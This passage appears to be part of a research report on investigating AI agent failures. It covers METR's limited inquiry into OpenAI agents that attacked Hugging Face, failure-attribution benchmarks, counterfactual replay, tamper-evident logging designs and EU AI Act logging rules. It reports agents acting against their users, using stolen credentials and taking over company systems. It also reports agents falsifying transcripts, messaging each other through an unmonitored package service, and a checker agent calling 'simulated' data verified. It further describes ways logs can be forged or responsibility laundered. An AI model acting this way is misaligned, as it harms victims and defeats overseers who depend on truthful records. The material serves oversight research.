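In late July, before its work at OpenAI began, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so it did not regard the attack as a one-off. It wanted investigators to establish which training had encouraged the behavior and whether the company's planned fixes would work. At OpenAI, the investigators got only part of the access METR had asked for.

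| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Experiments that leave out parts of the training data | None |
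| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

METR also accepted that narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, and there was demand for those facts. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for details that others could study. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. The outside investigators published theirs the same day, but they had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had not agreed to check its claims.

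The main objection to this arrangement is that the company under investigation controlled it. A LessWrong forum commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* was glad that OpenAI had let outsiders in, but thought the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. The commenter asked why nobody was independently investigating the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. The complaint seems fair, particularly since those agents may have been able to alter the records of the earlier attack.

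Voluntary access had advantages. The investigators were at work nine days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, whereas the panel that EU law required for the Iberian blackout spent months asking companies for data. OpenAI's staff answered questions, and the company gave the investigators more data when they showed that some was missing.

But OpenAI could also have refused. After the first visit, the investigators asked for a broader set of transcripts, and OpenAI chose to continue with the transcripts they already had because collecting more would take too long. It supplied the larger set only after the investigators wrote in a draft that they might be missing important events. If OpenAI had not invited them back a third time, their report would have been based on about 30% of the agents' activity and would not have mentioned that the agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

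## Experiments in finding the agent responsible for a failed task

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on an AI model to read transcripts that were too long for people. Researchers have measured how well models do this on much smaller failures, where a handful of agents work on a question together and get it wrong. In this task, which they call automated failure attribution, a model receives the log of a failed run and has to name the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive error.

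### The Who&When dataset

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and the logs of those runs average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Their logs are about three times as long.

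The definition of a decisive error is formal. Let *τ* be the run, and let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace agent *i*'s action at step *t* with a correct one, let the rest of the run follow from that, and call the result *τ*(*i*, *t*). The action was a decisive error if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*(*i*, *t*)) = 0

If several actions meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause. This is the but-for test with two changes. It replaces the original action with a correct one instead of just removing it, so somebody has to decide what would have been correct. It also identifies only one cause, even when several actions would pass the ordinary test.

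The human labellers read each log and judged what would have happened, without rerunning anything. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels and initially disagreed about some of the others, but agreed on one answer per run after discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as a property of the failures, because different analysts can reasonably name different steps.

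Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of putting the question to a model. It could read the whole log at once. It could read one more step at a time and stop when it thought it had reached the decisive error. Or it could say which half of the log contained the error, then which half of that half, until one step remained. On the short logs, GPT-4o got these results when it also knew the right answer to the original question:

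| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 24.0% |

Reading everything at once seems to help a model judge which agent went wrong, while going step by step makes it attend more closely to details. Repeated halving uses about twice as many tokens as a single reading, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Going step by step used about five times as many, because the model rereads everything so far at each step.

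Zhang and colleagues' headline accuracy figures, 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the responsible step, are averages over several conditions. They come from different methods, so no method achieved both. Some results were worse than guessing. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, especially for steps, and the best step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs was 8.8%.

### Where accuracy stands now

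Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models identified the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The best result for identifying the right agent was 82%, on the long logs. The long-log figures are rough because the percentages imply a test set of just 28 logs. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on steps by 39% to 36%, a difference of one log.

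Other researchers have trained models for this task. *AgenTracer* describes one with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points. Its training labels came from rerunning failed tasks with a step changed and from inserting errors into successful runs.

*Who&When Pro*, a successor from the original group, also planted errors to produce its 12,326 failed runs. Its pipeline exactly replays the start of a successful run, injects an error, and lets the agents continue. The correct label is then known without human judgment, which looks like a clear improvement on human labels.

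But a planted error can leave traces unrelated to why it was an error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave a simple word-counting classifier one step of a run at a time, so it could not compare steps. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of one system and 95% of the 3,276 runs of another. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the error in almost every run, so always choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59%.

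Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, those models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most nine. The trained models had mostly learned to detect where the reasoning stopped. Results on another benchmark suggest that relying on such cues matters for real failures. A word-counting classifier found 66% of that benchmark's planted errors but only 20% of its natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones.

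Natural failures cause a different problem, since many have no decisive step to find. In tests of customer-service agents, Naagarajan and Streif (*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, 2026) checked every failed run for an action that put the goal out of reach. Only 66 of 596 runs had one. In the rest, the agent stopped too early, and by convention the label went to the point where it gave up. Always choosing the last step, without reading the log, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time in three of their sets of runs. An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the score of such a rule. On Who&When, the best simple rules score only 16% on short logs and 12% on long ones, so the recent results there do reflect some reading of the logs.

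### What a single culprit hides

An invented log shows what can go wrong even with perfect labels. A user asks for the current price of 12 chairs. They cost €45 each, so the right answer is €540.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | Asks the team for the price of 12 chairs |
| 2 | Searcher | Takes a price of €40 from last year's catalogue |
| 3 | Calculator | Multiplies by 10 instead of 12 and gets €400 |
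| 4 | Checker | Approves €400 without looking anything up |
| 5 | Manager | Reports €400 |

Correcting only the Searcher gives €450, and correcting only the Calculator gives €480. Both answers are still wrong, so neither step is a decisive error under the definition. The failure is again overdetermined, because either mistake alone was enough to cause it. A labeller who has to name one agent would probably choose the Searcher because it went wrong first, but a developer who then repaired only the Searcher would still get a wrong answer.

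Under the definition itself, all the blame strangely goes to the Checker, which made neither mistake. A careful Checker would have found both mistakes and sent the work back, so step 4 is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This result depends on what counts as a correct check, because a Checker responsible only for arithmetic would have caught one mistake and approved €480.

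Now suppose the Searcher had found the right price, but the Calculator calculated €450 and the Checker approved it. Correcting either the Calculator or the Checker would have produced €540, so both are but-for causes. Under the rule about the earliest step, however, only the Calculator is blamed, so the developer would fix it and keep a Checker that approves whatever it receives.

Both patterns seem to be common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs in detail, 88 of them from Who&When. In 34 runs, a second independent fault also contributed to the failure. In 68, something in the log contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. No human checked these annotations,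 so the counts may be off, but the second pattern would still be common even if they were moderately wrong.

Labels can also miss a cause when the labeling scheme has no category for it. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that the model supplier's content filter had crashed 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labels blame the orchestrator, whose request the filter had blocked, in four of the 25 runs and another agent in the other 21. Those labels aren't necessarily wrong, since a better step earlier might have finished the task before the crash. But answers in Who&When must name an agent, so nobody could have blamed the software. The finding did not depend on Claude's judgment, and it casts doubt on every score for the long logs.

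### Rerunning the task instead of reading about it

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a log cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. It says that anyone who blames a past step should test the claim by counterfactual replay. Nobody could replay the flash crash, but researchers who run their own agents can replay a task by restoring the computers those agents work on.

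Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did something similar for a coding agent. They restarted it many times from points in its own failed runs, without changing anything, to estimate *V*(*t*), the chance of success after step *t*. The damage done by step *t* is *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*). Suppose the chance starts at 50%, falls to 40% after the first step, to 10% after the second and to zero after the third. The steps then account for 20%, 60% and 20% of the loss. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these shares always add up to 100%. A step that improves the agent's chances gets a negative share.

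In 30 of 47 failed runs, no single drop in the chance of success made up half of the total loss. Shen and colleagues call this "erosion", and it resembles diffuse causation within a single agent's run. In the other 17, one drop made up at least half of the loss. It usually came early, often when the agent read something and adopted a wrong diagnosis. In one run, the chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

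Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also read the logs and named the first mistake. Only seven of their 188 answers matched the step with the largest drop in the measured chance of success. At about two thirds of the steps they named, that chance did not fall. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each named a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs.

This is strong evidence that the first mistake in a log is often not what made the run fail. It reflects less badly on the models than it seems to, because Shen and colleagues had asked them for the first mistake, and an agent can recover from a mistake. The measurements are also noisy. With 16 reruns on each side of a step, a real fall from 40% to 30% would be missed about a third of the time.

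In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) judged diagnoses by whether acting on them helped the agent succeed. They collected 62 failures by agents running the back office of a simulated online shop. A model read each failed run, chose a step and supplied one replacement action. The original agent then continued from there five times. As a control, Canale and Soulis restored the same point, repeated the agent's original action, and let it continue five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

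The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points and the weakest by 32, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step to change but ranked eighth at repairing the run, so agreement is a doubtful substitute for testing. A later action can sometimes undo an earlier mistake, so a successful repair does not prove that the chosen step was the original cause, which would matter to a court but perhaps not to a developer.

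### Why one successful rerun proves little

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same agent can fail a task and then pass it with nothing changed. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file at its third turn and fixed a bug. In a rerun, the agent opened the documentation instead and failed. The paper warns that a single pair of runs does not establish that reading the test file made the difference.

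In a control experiment, Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, and the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. At that rate, a worthless correction would appear to work in more than one rerun out of four, twice in a row about 8% of the time, and three times in a row about 2% of the time. Three straight successes are therefore fairly good evidence, provided the investigator already knows the agent's normal success rate from that point. That rate varies a lot (in another collection Canale and Soulis cite, unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures), so each investigation has to measure it.

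Five reruns can be too few to show whether a correction changed the outcome, as one of their cases illustrates. An agent had paid a customer's refunds but sent an incomplete email. Seven models proposed a better email at step 43, and with it the agent succeeded in all five reruns, while the control succeeded in one of five. If the email made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five reruns, while the control succeeded in three. A gap that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time if the change had no effect, so these reruns are only weak evidence that it did harm.

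The number of reruns needed depends mostly on how much the correction improves the success rate. The table shows how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the agent succeeds 28% of the time without the correction.

| Success rate with the correction | Reruns with it | Reruns without it |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 15 | 15 |
| 58% | 42 | 42 |
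| 48% | 92 | 92 |
| 38% | 346 | 346 |

A few dozen reruns can confirm that a step decided the outcome, but confirming that a step contributed a little to a gradual failure would take hundreds.

More reruns do not help if the restored starting point is wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The saved copies were identical, yet the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies omitted the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. Comparing restored runs with each other did not reveal the fault, because they all shared it. Checking only for success or failure would also have missed it, because the final grades were the same in every case.

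Searching a whole log for the decisive step is harder than testing one suspected step. If an investigator tests 60 harmless steps at the 5% level, about three will look decisive by chance. Shen and colleagues concentrated their reruns where the chance of success seemed to be falling, and still used an average of 331 reruns per failed run. In simulations, their procedure identified the exact step with the largest drop in that chance only 28% of the time. They did better at finding a point of no return, after which they could be fairly confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15%, and found one in all 47 runs.

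## Designs for records and replay that can survive a dispute

Researchers who rerun their own agents can usually trust the logs, because they recorded the logs themselves and nobody stands to be blamed. After a real accident, anyone who might be blamed has reason to dispute both the log and the rerun. Two designs from August 2026 try to prepare for this. HANSARD, by Sardianos and colleagues, specifies how to record a group of agents and analyse the records after harm occurs, but nobody has built it. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) built and tested a system that combines signed records with a graded analysis of causes.

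### A sealed record can still be false

An agent's log normally comes from its harness, the program that passes the model's requests to software tools and returns the results. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

The standard protection against undetected edits to a log is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the later hashes, so the operator has to publish the latest hash regularly somewhere the operator cannot alter it.

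A hash chain shows that nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it, but the harness may have written something false. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by making a coding harness called aider falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain check passed in all 28. The check would also have passed for the transcripts that agents falsified in July 2026, because those logs accurately recorded false results.

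Logs can be misleading even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in those records showed a gap.

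Careful reading does not reliably reveal altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers to identify the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

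### Recording outside the agents' reach

HANSARD places recording programs, called witnesses, at five points that an agent has to pass through in order to act. The witnesses are not agents, so they cannot follow instructions in the text they record. They keep their signing keys in secure hardware. The table uses the earlier example of agents looking up the price of chairs.

| Capture point | What a witness might record |
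|---|---|
| Model call | The text sent to the model and the model's reply |
| Tool call | A request to a supplier's website and the page it returned |
| Message | The Searcher tells the Calculator that a chair costs €45 |
| Memory write | The Searcher saves €45 as the current price |
| Delegation | The Manager assigns the price search to the Searcher |

Each witness numbers its entries. If entries 41, 42 and 44 survive, an investigator knows that 43 is missing. If someone has edited entry 42, the hash chain shows it. The numbers also put the events on one channel in order without relying on clocks, which were too inaccurate to order some events at US brokers.

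Numbering reveals a lost event only if the witness had already numbered it, so a dishonest witness could omit an event before numbering it and leave no gap. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent this within a single organisation. Their remedy is to compare the records of witnesses that different organisations control.

Dai and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. Their test environment recorded model traffic and the processes that ran in a separate ledger outside the harness. An event found only in the ledger suggested that the harness's log had omitted something, and an event found only in the log suggested a fabrication. In the GPT-5.5 runs, for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. This is strong evidence that a second record helps. But the researchers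 kept the ledger themselves and had no stake in the result, whereas a company accused of causing harm might control both records.

HANSARD also requires the operator, before the agents start work, to publish a sealed list of the channels it will record and the known channels it will not. A court could then distinguish evidence that nobody had planned to keep from evidence that had disappeared.

### From records to possible causes

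HANSARD adds each entry to a causal graph as it arrives. The graph's points are people, agents, model calls, pieces of text, tool calls and stored memories, and its arrows show who delegated, wrote or read what. If the Searcher saved an old price and the Calculator read it, an investigator could follow the arrows from the wrong total back to last year's catalogue.

A complete graph would be unusable because every word a model reads might affect everything it does afterwards. The design therefore groups text by source and uses quick measures, such as similarity of wording, to choose which arrows to test. Only rerunning the episode without the text counts as evidence that the text had an effect.

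The causal graph does not link an agent's explanation of its own reasoning to other events, because the explanation may be wrong or self-serving. Investigators can still read it for evidence of motive, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face.

Du and Chen rely more heavily on what agents report. In Audita, each agent has to cite the messages it is acting on, and the system treats each citation as an admission that the message led to the action. This gives investigators a causal graph with little extra work. But an agent could cite a message that didn't influence it, and the system has no obvious way to check that the agent has cited everything that did.

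### Replay with one agent removed

To test a suspected cause, HANSARD replays the episode with one agent suppressed and the others free to react. The replay needs the model version, the random seeds and all the tool responses from the original run. The agent's effect is how much removing it lowers the probability of harm, so this is a but-for test that allows for randomness.

Suppose agent A deletes a database while agent B stands by to delete it if A does not. If investigators replay the run without A, B deletes the database instead, so A appears to have had no effect. They can correct for this by pinning B, which means forcing it to repeat its recorded behaviour. Since B did nothing in the original run, it does nothing in the replay. The database then survives, which shows that A was a cause of the deletion.

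Pinning does not help when all the agents acted at once. In the invented market with three sellers, pinning B and C makes them repeat their sales, which are enough to break the market without A.

The investigators would have to remove two sellers together. Three sellers make only three pairs, but 700 agents make 244,650, and removing only two agents may not change the outcome. Sardianos and colleagues would therefore report a failed search as "no cause found" within a stated limit, never as proof of innocence. They worry that someone could exploit this by spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents until none is a but-for cause, a tactic they call attribution laundering.

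### The synergy residual

To detect this pattern, Sardianos and colleagues compare the effect of removing the whole group with the effects of removing its members one at a time:

synergy residual = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each alone) / effect of removing all agents

Removing all three sellers prevents the harm, but removing only one does not, so the residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. In a chain where one agent finds a password, another logs in with it and a third deletes the files, removing any one agent prevents the harm, so the residual is (1 − 3)/1 = −2.

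| Case | Removing all | Sum of removing each | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sellers of 40; breaks at 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three sellers of 40; breaks at 81 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Chain of three necessary agents | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| One agent acting alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two planners, either one enough, plus a dispatcher and a robot | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A value near 1 means that the group caused harm that removing any single member would not have prevented. This is useful in court for rebutting a defendant who argues that the harm would have happened anyway. But the first two rows show that the residual is as sensitive to the breaking point as the but-for test it uses.

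The last row shows a worse problem. Either planner's order would have caused the accident, but both orders passed through the same dispatcher and robot. The dispatcher and robot were each necessary, and their effects outweigh the planners' zeros. The resulting residual of −1 looks like that of a chain and hides the redundancy between the planners. Someone laundering responsibility could produce the same result by sending every order through one extra relay. Investigators would also need to see the individual effects, or calculate the residual separately for each group of similar agents. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed cases.

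They also propose a live warning when many interchangeable agents could carry out the same consequential action. Ordinary redundancy would also trigger this warning. For example, the three copies of its DNS Enactor that Amazon ran for reliability would look much like an attempt at laundering.

### How Audita handles shared causes

In Audita, each message carries its author's signature, its citations and the effect the author expects. After an accident, the system examines three complications that a search for a single culprit handles badly.

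**Preemption.** The system discards any command that did not contribute to the harm. In the version of the three-seller story where C's order arrived after the market had broken, it would discard C and find A and B each fully responsible. This requires recording both each command and its effects.

**Overdetermination.** The system finds the smallest sets of remaining commands whose removal would have prevented the harm. Each member's grade is 1 divided by the sum of the set's size and the number of other events that had to be pinned. If three sellers' orders all arrived in time, any two form a smallest set, so each seller gets 1/2, as under Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues concluded that Chockler and Halpern's measure does not apply under the 2015 definition of a cause, which both designs use. Du and Chen recover the measure by counting the agents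 that must be removed together.

To handle omissions, the operator registers each agent's duties in advance. Suppose a supervisor has a duty to stop a robot when a person enters its area, but doesn't send the stop command. The model treats the missing command as an event that could have happened, and the replay inserts it. The robot's movement and the missing command are both but-for causes, but only the supervisor has breached a duty.

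Audita reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can find that an agent broke a rule but did not affect the outcome. The choice of duties matters a great deal. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but kept the causal facts the same, the findings of culpability changed in about 70% of cases. Registering the duties beforehand at least means that people argue about the standard before they know whom it will hurt.

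### What the experiments found

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems, with some faults introduced on purpose. They also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated accidents involving robots and their controllers. The score adds up the differences between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Error on maths teams | Average error on simulated accidents |
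|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Shapley values | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| A language model reading the whole log | 0.59 | 0.30 |

The comparison favors Audita because the correct answers use its own definitions of responsibility and duty. Separate code computed the answers for the simulated accidents, so the perfect score shows that the software works as Du and Chen intended. The other methods lose points partly because they measure something else. For example, a method that names a single culprit can never match an answer that splits responsibility equally between two parties. The test used Qwen2.5-72B to read the logs, and that model is far behind current ones.

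A more persuasive test used 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused. Audita attributed none of them to an agent, whereas the language model attributed all of them to one, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

Audita's advantage disappears when it cannot rerun anything. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, while the same language model scored between 41% and 51% from the logs alone.

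Du and Chen based their simulated accidents on 42 public records of real robot accidents. None of the real accidents was overdetermined. Where several things had gone wrong, each was necessary for the accident, so the ordinary but-for test would have identified them all. Du and Chen therefore took their overdetermined cases from legal and philosophical writing. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that overdetermination may be more common among software agents, which are easy to copy.

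### Forged, deleted and manipulated evidence

Du and Chen also attacked the records with forged entries. The forgeries failed the signature check and did not change Audita's verdict. When the researchers removed the signatures and ran the same attribution method on the same text, the forgeries led it to blame an innocent party in all 450 attempts.

A signature cannot prevent a record from being deleted, so Audita reports a range for each party's responsibility when evidence is missing. Suppose either of two commands would have caused an accident on its own, and someone deletes one of them. The sender of the surviving command might be one of two causes or the only one, so its responsibility lies between 1/2 and 1. In 450 deletion tests, the range always contained the right answer, and Audita identified whose message was missing.

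Insiders with valid keys can mount a subtler attack that makes an innocent agent a real cause of an accident. In one version, an agent followed the rule "if the victim sends its usual message, issue a dangerous command and cite that message; otherwise behave normally". Without the victim's message there would have been no accident, so the victim was a but-for cause. This attack and a similar one made an innocent agent fully involved in all 600 trials. Audita never found the victim culpable, because the victim had breached no duty. Better records and replay cannot replace rules about conduct, because both would correctly show that the accident depended on the victim.

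### When several organisations hold the record

When agents from different companies work together, nobody holds the full record of what they did. Reid and colleagues recommend that these companies share an identity system and a log in which any participant can detect alterations. Each company would sign the part of the log that covers its own agents. The signature makes it hard for the company to change its account later, but it does not prove that the recorded actions happened.

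An investigator also has to connect each action to the person or company behind it. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this link breaks, even inside one company: several people share an account, one agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or nobody has linked the agent's identity to a responsible owner. They recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity and a named owner. Existing technical standards allow this within a company.

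Knowing the owner is not enough if permissions change. In one of their examples, a company lets an agent spend up to $20,000, then realises mid-negotiation that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. To settle the dispute, the record would have to show what the agent had permission to do when it committed the money.

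Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026, *Agent Flight Recorder*) built a logging system that can record who approved each action, when, and what request the approver saw. If one agent delegated the task to another, the entry also gives the scope of the delegated authority and the hash of the matching entry in the first agent's log. An outsider could use these hashes to trace a delegation back across company boundaries. But a recorded approval shows only that someone agreed, not how carefully they considered the request. Reid and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex.

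On the open internet, no authority can require every agent to have a verified identity. Reid and colleagues compare this to website security before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated certificate service that most of the web now uses. No equivalent exists for agents. Security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. Identity systems also depend on agents using their own credentials, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen ones.

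### Grading the strength of a finding

Sardianos and colleagues want every finding to carry one of four grades, which limit what an investigator may claim.

| Grade | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account based on ordinary logs | Hypotheses only |
| E1 | Sealed logs, with checks for changes and gaps | A description of what the logs recorded |
| E2 | E1 plus replay, with a stated margin of error | A claim about causes |
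| E3 | E2 plus independent witnesses in separate organisations | Naming a responsible person or organisation |

This would discourage investigators from blaming someone just because a story is plausible, but the limits seem too rigid. There is no indication in the published accounts that OpenAI had sealed its logs before July 2026, so under these rules the conclusion that its agents attacked Hugging Face would be only a hypothesis, despite the matching credentials in the two companies' records and OpenAI's own admission. Nor could investigators name Amazon as responsible for its own outage, because no second organisation had witnessed what its programs did. The grades would work better as a warning about weak evidence than as a ban on using other kinds of evidence.

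### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Sealing a log takes little processing time, storage or money. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes on a public blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. At those rates, sealing the 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board in July 2026 would have taken about 3.4 seconds of processing, 36 megabytes and $1.61. These figures do not include witnesses at all five of HANSARD's capture points or storage for everything the agents read and wrote. Sardianos and colleagues say that nobody has worked out whether the overhead of their full design would be acceptable on a busy system.

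Analysis takes much longer. Audita's search time for causes doubles with each additional candidate. Searching 14 candidates took about a minute, so 30 would take about 47 days, and searching hundreds would be impossible without first reducing their number.

Detailed logs can also expose personal data and trade secrets. All three designs address this by publishing only hashes, which reveal almost nothing about the content. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor selected events and keep the rest encrypted. But if a court orders the operator to hand over a higher-level key, the recipient can read a whole batch of events. Du and Chen's design lets an operator delete personal data and keep its hash, which preserves the seal but may destroy evidence that somebody later needs.

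Hashes can show that a company has not altered a log, but replay requires the model itself. A company that treats its model as a trade secret would have to let outsiders run it under supervision, or run the tests itself and ask the other side to trust the results.

### Unrecorded channels and inexact replay

Every design has trouble with influence that passes outside the recorded channels. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulation off the record, Audita's findings left out some of the responsibility but did not shift it to anyone else. Real agents may find channels that nobody expected, as they did in July 2026 when they exchanged messages through a service meant for software packages. HANSARD's witnesses would probably have recorded this as a series of tool calls, and an investigator would still have had to recognise it as a conversation.

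Exact replay can fail even when investigators have the model and the random seeds. Du and Chen had to run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together changes the rounding in the model's calculations and can change its output. Companies that offer models over the internet may also update them without notice. If nobody can reproduce the original conditions well enough, Sardianos and colleagues would make no claim about causes.

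Du and Chen instead accept inexact replays, repeat them with and without an agent, and require a large enough difference in how often harm occurs. Suppose an investigator wants 95% confidence that removing the agent lowers the risk of harm by at least 10 percentage points. By their formula, an observed drop of 50 points would require 55 replays with the agent and 55 without it, while a drop of 20 points would require 877 of each. For an episode like the July attack, which involved hundreds of agents over several days, even 110 replays would be very expensive.

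None of these designs has evidence from a real dispute. Dai and colleagues used 14 coding tasks, Du and Chen used maths problems and simulated robots, and Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly artificial workloads. In a harder test, two companies would run agents together, an outside team would secretly cause a failure, and each company's experts would have a reason to blame the other company.

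## European law: logging duties and presumptions of causation

Adopting the technical designs for better records is voluntary, and a company that expects blame has little reason to do so. European Union law can force companies to keep some records and to hand them over in court. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers logging and accident reporting. The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation and relieves injured people of part of the burden of proving what caused their loss.

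### Six months of logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Broadly, a system is high-risk if it performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it is used for a listed purpose, such as hiring, marking exams or assessing creditworthiness.

The logs that the EU AI Act requires must help companies and authorities notice risks and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies what to record only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as facial images. It doesn't require other systems to record messages from other companies' agents or to seal their logs against tampering. A log could therefore comply with the Act and still not show which agent passed misleading information to another.

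Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An injured person has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, so unless another law requires longer storage, a company can lawfully delete the logs before a claim arrives. Sardianos and colleagues add that these duties assume an operator that controls its own logs, and so do not fit a chain of events that crosses several companies.

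*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the logging duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | August 2, 2026 |
| Logging for the listed uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Logging for regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| All duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

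Outside the public sector, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells one copy of a hiring agent in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the logging rules. Companies update AI agents often, so how long an agent stays exempt will often depend on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

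The same regulation gives the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, sole supervision of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The office can inspect the developer's premises, demand explanations, and order the developer to keep any data needed to check compliance. METR had no such powers when it investigated OpenAI. The AI Office may use information it collects with these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an injured person cannot count on getting a copy.

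### Reporting an incident before finding its cause

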